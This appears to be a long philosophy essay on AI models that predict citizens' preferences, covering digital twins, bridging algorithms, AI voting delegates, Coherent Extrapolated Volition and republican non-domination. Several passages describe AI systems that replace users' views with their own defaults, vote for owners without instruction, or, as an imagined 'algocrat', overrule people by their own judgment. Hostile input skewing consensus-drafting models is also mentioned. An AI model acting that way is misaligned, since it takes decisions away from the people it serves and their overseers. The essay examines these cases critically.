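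The study also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. This is roughly what an election lets people express, since they have to vote for a whole programme. The rule was right 71 percent of the time in predicting which of Lula's proposals left-wing participants would choose, while every model was right at least 80 percent of the time. Llama 2 beat the rule by 15 percentage points. Across the six models and both political camps, the models did better than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When both policies came from the same candidate, the rule could not make a prediction, but the models were right between 65 and 77 percent of the time.

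So the models captured something that party loyalty misses. But a model could beat the bundle rule just by learning which proposals are popular overall, without distinguishing between voters.

The predictions also helped estimate what the whole group of 267 volunteers wanted. The researchers scored each policy by the share of its pairings that it won. Scores from a random 5 percent of participants, about 13 people, accounted for only about 30 percent of the variation in the full group's scores. Adding predicted choices for about fifty more participants raised this to about 75 percent. When the researchers started with a quarter of the participants, adding predictions raised it by only 7 to 10 percentage points. These results are for the volunteers, not for Brazil's population as a whole.

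### Interviews and long questionnaires

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how much AI predictions improve when the model has more information about each person. An AI voice interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions, and the participants also filled in surveys. A language model then predicted their answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, without seeing those answers. The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

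| Basis of the prediction | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Interview and surveys, with a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person's answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographic traits such as age, sex, income and party were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer for everyone. With the interview and surveys, the model closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the consistency with which people repeated their own answers.

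Peng, Gui and colleagues got much worse results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They built AI twins of Americans who had each answered over 500 questions, then compared the twins' answers with those the same people gave in 19 new studies on subjects from politics to privacy. Across 164 outcomes, the twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Random answers scored 0.629. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and one with only demographic traits scored 0.746, which was not statistically different from the full twins' score.

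The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart. The correlation between their answers and the real ones averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic traits alone. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins' answers rose and fell exactly with their humans' answers, and 0 would mean no relation. The twins' correlation was lower for political questions. Switching to other models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, did not raise the average above 0.23.

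*Synthetic Personalities*, a study of German digital twins by Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), reached a correlation of 0.59 across 500 people and 183 held-back questions. Its best accuracy, 78.8 percent, gives credit for near misses, so it is not the share of answers the twins got exactly right.

The novelty of the questions probably explains much of the difference. The German twins predicted answers from the same survey that supplied their information, while Peng and colleagues wrote new studies. Someone who has reported how satisfied she is with her job and income has already revealed much about her satisfaction with life. A mayor would usually be closer to the harder case, because governments tend to need predictions about proposals that people have not yet discussed.

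### Right about the town, wrong about its residents

Suppose a model has the correct totals for the reservoir vote, 400 in favour and 600 against, but no information about who is on which side. It randomly labels 400 residents as supporters. On average, the result looks like this:

| | Predicted in favour | Predicted against |
|---|---|---|
| Really in favour (400) | 160 | 240 |
| Really against (600) | 240 | 360 |

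The model gets the total exactly right but mislabels 480 people. If it predicted that everyone would vote no, it would mislabel only 400 people but count no supporters. So accuracy about the total doesn't guarantee accuracy about individuals, or vice versa. A mayor planning a budget may need only the total, but a mayor who tells a particular protester that she really wants the reservoir needs to be right about her.

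Some recent models predict the answers of groups well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) measured error as the share of a group's predicted answers that would have to move to another option to match the real survey. In one test of 2,145 results, each for one group on one question, predicting the national result for every group misplaced 5.1 percent of answers. Assuming that each group differed from the nation as it had in the last survey misplaced 4.1 percent, and Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 misplaced between 3.7 and 3.9 percent. These errors are small, but the models received the national result as a starting point, and most of the questions had appeared in earlier surveys. The test shows that models can predict how a group such as young people differs from the rest of the country, but it didn't test whether they can work out the national result themselves.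 Imam founded a company that is developing a commercial product of this kind.

Without such a starting point, predictions for a whole group can also be inaccurate. The average answer from Peng and colleagues' twins typically differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers calculated that asking ten people would give a similar error.

Even correct totals on every question may not show who wants what. Suppose half the town favours the reservoir and half favours a new water levy. A plan that includes both will fully satisfy 500 people if they are the same half, but nobody if everyone who wants the reservoir opposes the levy. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked for this problem in simulated samples based on two American surveys. For each real respondent, they found the simulated one with the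 most similar set of 100 answers. They then scored each sample on how closely it matched the real respondents. A score of 1 meant it matched them as closely as another group of humans would, and higher scores meant a worse match.

The six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. Drawing each answer separately at random, in proportion to the real totals, scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other, although each simulated person's answers are then unrelated to one another. The comparison favours random drawing because it used the real totals. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' totals too, the models did slightly better than random drawing, but still worse than a standard statistical method that also used the links between pairs of answers. More capable models and longer prompts sometimes helped, but never enough to beat that method.

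Simulated people also tend to be too much alike. The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies varied less than the people they imitated on 154 of 164 outcomes. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated residents of Singapore with real ones and found that the simulated answers varied less on every question. When asked whether political violence is justifiable, the simulated residents all gave the same answer, though the real ones did not. This kind of error would especially mislead a ruler who already believes that the people have a single will, because dissenters would be missing from the data.

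Models also predict some groups better than others. In the Brazilian study, all six models were more accurate for left-wing participants than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate. The twins also overstated some of their human counterparts' views, such as their willingness to pay taxes for better healthcare and their acceptance of algorithms in hiring.

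Errors that mostly favour one side can change a result even when the model is right about most people. Suppose 520 residents oppose a levy and 480 support it, and a model correctly predicts the views of 900 of the 1,000. If 70 of its errors turn opponents into supporters and only 30 do the reverse, it will predict that the levy passes by 520 to 480. If the 70 are mostly labourers about whom the model has little information, they lose a vote they would have won.

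### Filling in a table of votes

Another approach starts from people's reactions to one another's proposals. On Polis, a website that Colin Megill launched in 2014, people write short statements about an issue and mark other people's statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Taiwan's government used it to consult the public on rules for Uber. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most of the table is empty, because nobody votes on everything. Revel and Pénigaud explain that in such systems an algorithm summarises each person's votes in a few numbers, so that people who vote alike get similar numbers, and then sorts people into groups.

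The same idea can fill the gaps. Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to choose fact-checking notes, predicts how person *u* would rate note *n* with this formula:

rating = *m* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *m* is the same for everyone, *i*ᵤ is how generous the person is as a rater, and *i*ₙ is how well people rate the note regardless of their viewpoint. The last term is positive if the person and the note lean the same way and negative if they lean opposite ways. The algorithm sets all these numbers to fit the ratings it has.

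In the reservoir town, let *m* be 0.4 and ignore differences in generosity. People in the centre have an *f*ᵤ of 1 and people in the valley have −1. The statement "Flood the valley" has an *i*ₙ of 0 and an *f*ₙ of 0.4, so its predicted rating is 0.8 in the centre and 0 in the valley. "Fix the leaking pipes first" has an *i*ₙ of 0.3 and an *f*ₙ of 0, so its predicted rating is 0.7 in both places. A system that selects statements with a high *i*ₙ will choose "Fix the leaking pipes first".

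Choosing statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree is called bridging. It can find common ground that a party debate would miss, but it does not measure what most people want. Revel and Pénigaud compare a statement that 80 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans support with one that 30 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans support. Bridging favours the second, but if the parties are the same size, 45 percent of people support the first and 32.5 percent the second. In an extreme case, in a group of 200, one member of each party might agree on something that the other 198 people reject, and the system could present it as representative.

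Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, reportedly predicts missing votes with 75 to 80 percent accuracy. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how people usually vote. If three quarters of all votes were "agree", a system that always predicted agreement would be right 75 percent of the time.

### Writing statements and predicting who will endorse them

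The formula cannot place a statement that nobody has rated. A language model can predict how a person would rate a new statement from what that person has written before, so it can also write statements and estimate their support. In generative social choice, which Sara Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, participants first answer open questions. A model then drafts a statement meant to satisfy a large group and predicts how much each person would like it. The method sets aside the people who would like it most and repeats the process for the rest.

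Fish and colleagues wanted a short list of statements in which every sizeable group is represented. With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people who share a view should find it on the list. The researchers proved that their method guarantees a version of this, but the guarantee does not cover people whose views the model predicts wrongly, so they also asked participants. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, report that 84 percent said their assigned statement on abortion policy captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is direct evidence, although reading a well-written statement may have influenced what participants thought. Revel and Pénigaud add that participants liked statements a model wrote in a single step about as much.

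The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, is designed to find one statement that a group can agree on.

1. Each participant writes an opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each participant would rank them.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the best few.
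5. The participants rank these themselves, criticise the winner, and vote again on revised versions.

In a large British study, participants preferred group statements written by an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, to those written by human mediators. The system used its predictions of participants' preferences only to shorten the list of candidate statements, and people who disliked the result could say so in the next round.

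*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where users don't have to join discussions themselves. An AI agent interviews each user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion in the user's name and rank the proposed statements. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. The opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity score of 0.75, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.65 for those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions were based on topic interviews, and similar opinions can still be accurate, but the pattern suggests that the model's own habits were replacing some of what users thought.

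Users can correct anything their agent writes, and they get a weekly email reminder to check. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site revised an opinion. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because people may not have read what their agents wrote. Gudiño-Rosero also shows that hostile input can skew systems that use language models to draft group statements.

### Questions that nobody has considered

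Suppose an engineer proposes storing the town's water in tanks under the football ground, an idea no resident has ever thought about. A model predicts that 55 percent would be in favour, and a poll the next day finds exactly that. After a month of argument about costs and flooding, support falls to 30 percent. The model correctly predicted people's first reaction but not their considered opinion. Revel and Pénigaud note that people often form an opinion on a policy only when someone asks, so their answer depends partly on how and when they are asked.

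When a survey question is well known, it is hard to tell whether a model is predicting the answers or remembering them. Peng and colleagues tested whether twins, like people, tend to stick with an option that someone has already selected for them. The twins showed a strong effect in a famous version of the experiment, which was probably in the model's training data, but none in a new version. A model's success with well-known survey questions may therefore overstate how well it would predict citizens' views on the football ground.

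*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that people often fail to do what they say they intend to do, so a model that matches survey answers may still mispredict behaviour. For example, residents might tell a pollster that they would use less water in August and then not do so. In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews and surveys improved predictions of attitudes but not of choices in games played for real money.

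Researchers can deal with some of these problems by comparing the model's predictions with a real vote or with meter readings. If the mayor claims to know what residents would want after hearing the evidence, researchers can record the model's prediction before a deliberative poll and compare it with the result. In each case, people may answer or act differently than the model predicted, which would show that the prediction was wrong.

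But suppose the participants spend a weekend with the hydrologists and still oppose the reservoir, and the mayor replies that they truly want it without knowing it. A model's accuracy record cannot support his claim, because it only shows how often the model's predictions matched what people later said or chose. It cannot show whether people have a "true will" that they continue to deny.

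## Do AI models of citizens' preferences revive the claim to know the true will?

Pollsters can forecast a vote without claiming to know anyone's true will. They have surveyed random samples since the 1930s, and a poll showing 55 percent support for a reservoir does not oblige anybody to vote for one. But developers now build models whose outputs are much further removed from what people have said. A ruler could use some of these models to argue that a vote failed to express what the people want.

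### From a forecast to a wiser self

Suppose the mayor of the reservoir town has a preference model and long interviews with all the residents. He could use the model to produce at least five kinds of output, which the table lists in order, starting with the one closest to what people say.

| Output | Example | Nearest idea in Rousseau | How residents could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely answer to a question that pollsters have asked | Support for the reservoir | Will of all, if people answer for private advantage | By answering |
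| Likely answer to a new question | Support for tanks under the football ground | The same | By answering once somebody asks |
| Informed answer | Their view after a weekend with the hydrologists | Either, depending on whether they answer as citizens | By deliberating and then disagreeing |
| Statement that opposed groups would accept | "Fix the leaking pipes first" | What the particular wills have in common | By rejecting the statement |
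| What they would want if they were wiser | Whatever the model works out | General will, if that is a fixed standard | No clear way |

For Rousseau, it matters which question people answer, so none of these outputs is the general will just because it is more refined than a poll. If the model predicts what would suit each resident, the total resembles the will of all, however well informed the residents are. With better rainfall data, the orchard owner will only know more exactly how much a flat water fee saves him. If the model predicts whether each resident thinks a rule is good for the town, the total is closer to what Rousseau's assembly would produce, though nobody has voted.

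A statement that opposed groups accept looks more promising, because Rousseau thought that what different interests have in common holds a society together, but it may only be a bargain between factions. For example, orchard owners and shopkeepers who agree on nothing else may agree to charge labourers more for water, and the model might present that as common ground.

Berlin's objection helps show when each output becomes dangerous. The official at the farmhouse could present coercion as the woman's own decision only by claiming that she already willed to leave. The mayor does the same whenever he treats a prediction as a decision the town has already made.

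If a model predicts 520 votes for a reservoir and a town's voters then cast 600 against it, the prediction was wrong. A mayor who builds the reservoir anyway, claiming that the model shows what people really think, is putting a prediction of the vote above the actual result.

The answer is less clear when many people stay at home. Suppose only 500 of the town's 1,000 voters turn out, and they reject a levy by 300 to 200. A model predicts that the other 500 would have supported it by 320 to 180, which would make the full count 520 to 480 in favour. The mayor can question the result without telling anyone that they are wrong about what they want, much as Robespierre pointed to the farmers and soldiers who could not attend the assemblies. But if the model is wrong about 20 of the 320 supporters and they oppose the levy, the full count is a tie. Some of those who stayed at home may also have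 been content to let the others decide. The prediction is a good reason to make voting easier and ask again, but a mayor who announces that the absent 500 have approved the levy is claiming to know the people's true will.

The mayor may be right that residents would favour the reservoir after hearing the hydrologists. But if he builds it as their choice, he treats a prediction of their informed answer as a decision they have made, which is the claim Berlin called an impersonation. He would make a similar mistake with common ground if he treated approval of a sentence as approval of a policy. People who agree that the town should fix its pipes first have not agreed to his budget for doing it. A prediction about residents' wiser selves makes this mistake easy from the start, because it describes as their wish something they may never have wished.

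### Software that votes for its owner

In 2018, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen a personal software delegate. Lechterman explains in *The Perfect Politician* that citizens would train these bots by answering surveys and sharing data, and the bots would then negotiate with one another and approve legislation. Hidalgo thought they could reduce the role of politicians or even replace them.

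There is a good argument for this. An election forces people to choose between whole programmes, and voting on each proposal separately would take too long. If the town decided 200 proposals a year and each took twenty minutes to consider, every voter would need about 67 hours. Gudiño-Rosero places Hidalgo's "augmented democracy" between representative and direct democracy, since people could express a view on each policy without studying them all. Handing political work to AI also has some public support. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51 percent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI, though only 31 percent of British respondents did.

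A software delegate need not claim to know anyone's true will. If I appoint it, can see how it votes and can overrule it, it acts on my authority. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a version that would return decisions to the citizen on the issues they care about most. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their higher-order goals, and "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals.

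People must be able to withdraw this consent. Suppose the orchard owner told his delegate last year to vote for his long-term interests, and he now objects to its vote for a metered charge. If his objection cancels the vote, the delegate is guiding him. But if the town keeps the vote, claiming that last year's instruction came from his better self, it is ruling him in the way Berlin described.

Rousseau would have objected sooner, since even the deputies he accepted for Poland had to follow instructions. An AI delegate voting on tanks under the football ground has no instructions about them. It can wait for instructions, which uses up the time it was meant to save, or it can decide for its owner. If it decides, the owner's silence has to count as agreement, even if he never noticed the vote. Few HABERMOLT users revised what their agents had written.

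Lechterman objects that politicians do more than register preferences, since they also negotiate, draw on expertise and have to answer to all their constituents, and that direct democracy favours citizens with more education, time or motivation. Hidalgo's supporters could fairly reply that a delegate helps the citizens who have no time. But influence may still be unequal, because the models in the Brazilian study predicted the choices of college-educated people more accurately than those of others. *Generative AI voting* also found that AI stand-ins match individual choices less well than collective results, and do worse on ballots with many options. A town's total might therefore be about right even though a resident's own delegate voted differently from how she would have.

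### Evidence for officials

Lim and Savulescu (2026), in *AI preference prediction and policy making*, defend a more modest use. They distinguish between using a model to give policymakers evidence and making it part of the decision procedure. As evidence, predictions could help officials find likely objections to a policy, check their own beliefs about what the public will accept, and justify proposals. They argue that the common worries about AI in policymaking are legitimate but that using models as evidence can avoid or reduce them.

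Their distinction answers much of the case against the mayor's model. If a water main bursts at three in the morning, he can't hold a ballot on which streets to cut off first, and a prediction of what residents would tolerate is better than a guess. Before the reservoir vote, he might have learned from the same model that many people cared about the graveyard in the valley, and he could have looked for another site. He doesn't need to say in either case that the residents have decided anything.

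Lim and Savulescu also distinguish predicting people's preferences from inferring their values, which needs more caution. The model may correctly predict that a woman will vote against the reservoir and correctly infer that she values her grandchildren's safety above almost everything. The mayor could combine her values with his drought figures and conclude that she wants the reservoir. But she may doubt the figures, or think her grandchildren would be better off with the valley. He can put the inference to her, and she can accept or reject it.

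Using a model can give a government a good deal of power even if the model only supplies evidence. Suppose the council never puts a proposal to the vote if the model predicts less than 40 percent support. Residents will never discover that they might have come to like the football-ground tanks, even though no one has overridden a ballot. This screening would help a government reserve for itself the right to make proposals, unless residents could also put questions on the ballot regardless of the model's predictions.

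### Why the outputs should not bind

Revel and Pénigaud reject the binding use of such models because they think no collective will exists apart from some procedure for representing it. For example, a secret ballot protects voters from pressure, while a public one makes them answer for their votes. The two may therefore produce different results, and neither simply uncovers an existing will. They cite the French philosopher Claude Lefort, who described the place of power in a democracy as empty, meaning that the people are sovereign but who they are and what they want always remain open to question. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that an AI summary of public opinion can guide public debate, as a compass would, but should not dictate what is decided.

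Revel and Pénigaud also consider the reply that, if a vote is just another imperfect procedure, perhaps a more detailed one should replace it. Isaac Asimov imagined this in his 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a supercomputer interviews one chosen voter and then decides who should run the country. They answer that voting has merits besides accuracy. Everybody can see that each ballot counts once, and knows that everybody else can see it too. Voters can hold an official responsible for a decision, while a language model can generate a plausible justification for almost anything and has nothing at stake. And if people come to regard a model as wiser than themselves, they may no longer feel entitled to question it.

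The complaint about transparency is strongest against a model that reads a thousand opinions and writes one conclusion. It is weaker against Hidalgo's software delegates if residents can look up how their own delegate voted and the town adds up the votes. Residents may not know why their delegate voted as it did, but people often don't know why their member of parliament did either. Responsibility is the harder problem because software cannot have a duty to explain its votes, even if a resident can switch off a delegate that votes badly.

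Lazar and Manuali add that some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, so automating them loses something even if the result is the same. If I send a machine to vote for me, the count may be the same, but I have not taken part. They also think people with unequal power and deep disagreements need fair, transparent procedures to settle their conflicts. They would keep language models well away from formal decisions and use them to strengthen public discussion.

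Hidalgo's supporters could answer that hardly anyone takes part in most public decisions now, so a delegate that votes on drain covers takes nothing away from citizens. That seems right for drain covers but less convincing for the valley, because the residents who went to vote on it wanted to settle the matter among themselves.

Models may also weaken the will they are built to predict. Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI*, argues that AI erodes the general will in four ways: private companies take over public debate, people's practices become more individual, personal and collective will wears away, and technology may become despotic. If delegates handle every vote on water, for instance, residents may stop forming opinions about it. The model would then have only old opinions to learn from, and the town might follow what its residents thought ten years ago.

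How often this would happen is an empirical question, and some people might think harder about politics if a delegate showed them how it planned to vote. Tallent's remedies also allow for technology. They include teaching people about AI, giving the public a say in decisions about AI, and building platforms for public participation. A model like Lim and Savulescu's could help run such a platform while people still formed and stated their own views.

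### What people would think

Fishkin's deliberative polls provide better evidence of informed preferences than any model, because the answers come from real people. Fishkin claims only to show what the public "would think", since most of the public did not take part.

He also says the result depends on the sample being a good "microcosm" of the population in both demographics and attitudes. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen residents favour the reservoir after their weekend, the figure for the whole town could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 70 percent. Self-selection adds further error. According to Revel and Pénigaud, typically only 8 to 13 percent of people accept an invitation to a citizens' assembly, a related format that produces recommendations. People willing to spend a weekend studying a reservoir may differ from their neighbours even when their ages and incomes match.

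Fishkin's team has recently tried to use AI to extend deliberation to a much larger public. This is a good way to deal with the gap between what people would choose if they were informed and what they do choose. If all the town's voters spent a weekend on the question and then voted for the reservoir, their informed preference would be their actual decision, and the mayor would have nothing to override.

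Other researchers have proposed the opposite approach of simulating a citizens' assembly and treating its conclusions as legitimate guidance for powerful AI systems. A simulation might forecast what an assembly would recommend, but it would lack the part of an assembly's authority that comes from people hearing one another out and taking responsibility for the result.

A model used to judge people's interests may also replace their views with its own defaults. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares models that act as delegates, mirroring what people say they want, with models that act as trustees, judging what would serve them in the long term. The trustee models leaned more towards their own default positions on questions without clear agreement. This is a problem for the mayor, whose town disagrees about the valley because people care about different things. A model's account of what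 they would want if they were wiser may partly reflect the model's own default positions.

### Extrapolating humanity's wishes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), took idealization much further. It described a goal for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, not a way to govern a town. The AI would predict what people would want if they had grown up further together and "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" (quoted in *LessWrong's Coherent Extrapolated Volition*). It would then act on the wishes that converged.

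In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but you know that the diamond is in box B. If you give him box B, you go against his words but serve what Yudkowsky calls his volition. Like Mill's man on the unsafe bridge, Fred can confirm this a moment later, by opening the box. Yudkowsky recognised that other cases are harder. He used "distance" to mean how much explanation people would need before they accepted what their extrapolated selves wanted. If the distance were great, they might find those wishes baffling.

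As safeguards, he proposed that the AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and that it need less agreement to hold back than to go ahead. He also considered a "last judge", a person who could inspect the predicted outcome and veto it. *Arbital's Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, recommends the goal only to developers who are "extremely confident" that they can align an AI with complicated targets. Part of the purpose was to stop the programmers from imposing their values on everyone else.

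These limits are stricter than any the mayor accepts. If the residents' extrapolated wishes still conflicted over the valley, the AI would leave it alone. But if those wishes converged, the AI could act against the stated wishes of nearly everyone alive. The last judge might prevent a disaster, but only that one person would have a veto, whereas Rousseau let everyone vote.

Yudkowsky soon came to regard the 2004 version as out of date, and critics have since questioned whether people's wishes would converge. The same person might reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they heard the arguments or their mood on the first day. Critics also object that the AI must decide what would make a person wiser before it can predict what the wiser person wants. Advisers might disagree about this, with one sending a confused friend to a website about rational thinking and another sending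 him to church. Some critics also complain that individuals would have no special say over wishes that concern their own lives.

The objection about wisdom weakens the true-will claim the most. If a secular education and a religious one would lead me to want different things, and I would be satisfied either way, then neither result is simply what I already want. Someone has to choose between the two kinds of improvement, and predicting my wishes can't settle that choice without already assuming an answer.

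### Clicks, words and aspirations

A ruler could also try to infer people's wants from their actions. Lechterman discusses Jamie Susskind's idea of a "data democracy", in which lawmakers would draw on data about people's travel, purchases, searches and even metabolic rates. Such data would be far more detailed than a vote, but Lechterman points out that impulse buying and endless scrolling may reveal our vices better than they reveal what we value. People may also have unreasonable preferences, such as a wish to dominate others.

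Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, make a related argument about how developers train AI. People say they want accurate and honest systems, but they tend to reward answers that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan therefore want AI to meet fixed standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever people's combined preferences are. Part of this argument reverses the mayor's, because it gives more weight to what people say they want than to what they click on.

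But Kazeev and Phan also say that these standards express what humans aspire to on reflection, while admitting that the standards rule out many values people actually hold. Applied to someone who sincerely thinks bribery is a normal way to get things done, this comes close to claiming that he wants honest government without knowing it. They don't need this claim. They could say, as Constant said of rights, that some things are wrong no matter who wants them.

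Lechterman imagines a ruler who takes that position about everything. His "algocrat" is an AI that governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good, and considers people's preferences only when it thinks they are relevant. Such a ruler would not revive the true-will claim, because it could overrule the town without pretending that the town had agreed, though there may be strong objections to it on other grounds.

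### What Robespierre did not have

Robespierre told the Convention how an honest popular vote on the king would come out, but he argued against holding one and treated a possible vote for mercy as a sign of intrigue. An honest forecaster would have to treat such a vote as a failed prediction. A ruler with a preference model could do better than Robespierre. He could test the model's predictions and learn how many people disagree with him, and the people it models could say that it was wrong about them.

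These improvements are real, but they apply mainly to the outputs closest to what people say. If the mayor's model correctly predicted nine of the last ten ballots, that is good evidence for its prediction of the next one, but none of those ballots tested its prediction of what residents would want if they were wiser. The mayor needs that untested prediction to justify building the reservoir, and he may be tempted to defend it by citing the model's record on ballots.

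It is also harder for one person to contradict a model that represents a group. Gudiño-Rosero notes that researchers can compare a personal digital twin with the preferences its owner expresses, while a collective twin has to combine many different viewpoints. If my twin predicts that I support the levy, I can say that I don't. But if a twin of the whole town predicts that the town supports it, my objection shows only that one resident disagrees. Showing that the town disagrees would take something like a vote.

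A ruler can remove each of the three advantages without changing the software. He can stop holding votes, so that the model's record ends with the last one. He can publish a single statement of what the town wants without disclosing that 40 percent reject it. If people fear him, they may give safe answers, and a model that predicts those answers will look extremely accurate. He can also tell anyone who contradicts the model that she has not yet understood what she wants.

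The differences therefore matter only if the mayor publishes the prediction before the vote, including the size of the expected opposition, people can answer freely, and a result that contradicts the model stands. If he had followed these rules with the reservoir, he would have learned from the vote of 600 to 400 that his model needed correcting or that he had asked it the wrong question, and the valley would not have been flooded.

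## Are people free under a benevolent ruler who follows an accurate model of their preferences?

Suppose the mayor of the reservoir town stops claiming to know what people truly will. He no longer holds elections, but he runs the town by a preference model that he checks against anonymous surveys, and it is almost always right. He adds a later bus when residents want one and cancels it when they no longer want to pay for it. He lets people criticise him, but nobody can remove him, and he could switch the model off at any time. The residents get what they want more reliably than most voters do, and he seldom interferes with them. Whether they are free depends on whether freedom concerns what happens to people or who has power over them.

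### The kindly master

Republican philosophers, who take their name from the Roman republic, define freedom as non-domination. This means that no one has unchecked power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. The historian Quentin Skinner traced this idea through Roman and early modern writers, and the philosopher Philip Pettit developed it into a political theory. For the Romans, the clearest example of an unfree person was a slave, who depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master. As Pettit (2024) explains in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, they considered a slave unfree even under a kindly master.

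The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a master who may whip his slaves whenever he likes but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom were only the absence of interference, these slaves would be freer than those of a cruel master, and a slave would become freer as he learned to keep his master in a good mood. Republicans reply that such a slave has a better life but is still a slave. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". In the town, the ruler studies the residents' moods, as the slave studied his master's. This makes life under him more comfortable, but he has as much power as before.

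*Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) applies Pettit's 1996 definition of domination to technology companies. Under that definition, one person dominates another to the extent that he meets three conditions.

1. He is able to interfere.
2. He can do so at will and with impunity.
3. He can do so in certain choices that are open to the other person.

The mayor meets all three conditions. He commands the police and controls the water supply, nobody can punish him for misusing them, and he could use them to close a newspaper or keep someone from moving house. Pettit counts force, penalties and deception as interference. He cares most about the basic liberties, such as the freedom to speak, meet others and change jobs. He thinks people have enough protection in these choices if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A resident who likes the mayor might still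 hesitate to complain to him about the mayor's nephew.

Berlin compared freedom to the number of doors open to a person. Pettit added that there must be no doorkeeper who can close them at will.

### Tracking and control

Every government interferes with people, if only by taxing them, so republicans need to explain when a government can interfere without dominating them. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit answered that the interference must track the interests people share, as they themselves see them. A good enough preference model might let a ruler pass this test. If residents all want clean wells and their mayor taxes them to maintain the wells, he is tracking a shared interest.

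Pettit later explained that he had meant a government forced to track people's interests, because a ruler might track them by luck. By *On the People's Terms* (2012), he was writing about power that the people control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled" only to be clearer, but Dzoba says in *Guarding Against Imperium* that he introduced a new idea, counter-control, to answer liberal critics. In either case, the later version excludes the mayor because nothing forces him to track what people want, even though he does.

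One of Pettit's examples shows what control adds. Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When she asks for it on Friday night and he refuses, he interferes with her on her own terms, and she can have the key on Saturday night. Suppose instead that Bob takes the key without asking, using a model that correctly predicts Andrea would like someone to lock up her alcohol. The cupboard may stay locked for the same hours, but Andrea gave no instruction and has no way to end the arrangement.

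In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit compares theories that justify a state by its benefits, its merits, or its relation to people's wills. He concludes that people escape domination only if they control the state. The mayor can offer people benefits, and perhaps merit, but not control.

The republican political theorist Frank Lovett thinks people can be free without controlling their government, as long as effective rules that everyone knows reliably constrain those in power. Suppose the town's constitution orders the mayor to follow the model, and an independent court removes him if he doesn't. On Lovett's account, the residents might then be free from the mayor's arbitrary power, even if they can never change the constitution. But the engineers who update the model would have much of the power he lost, so rules would have to constrain them too. Pettit thinks the residents would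 also need a share in making those rules.

### Four versions of the town

Suppose most residents of a town want to fish in the river on Sundays. An accurate model predicts this, and the mayor leaves the river open. An inaccurate model predicts that they want quiet Sundays, so he bans fishing. For each model, there is one version of the town where residents can challenge his decisions in court, repeal them by a vote and replace the model, and another where they can do none of this. The table shows whether the residents of each of the four towns count as free on three views of freedom.

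| Model | Can residents contest and replace it? | Preference satisfaction | Negative liberty | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | Free | Free | Free |
| Accurate | No | Free | Free | Unfree |
| Inaccurate | Yes | Unfree until they repeal the ban | Unfree until they repeal the ban | Free |
| Inaccurate | No | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |

If freedom means getting what one wants, it depends only on the model's accuracy. Pettit finds a version of this view in Thomas Hobbes, for whom an obstacle makes a person unfree only if it stops him from doing what he wants. Negative liberty gives the same answers here only because the accurate model happens to leave the river open. If most residents wanted the ban, a mayor following an accurate model would impose it. The majority would get what it wanted, but everyone, including people who never fish, would have less negative liberty.

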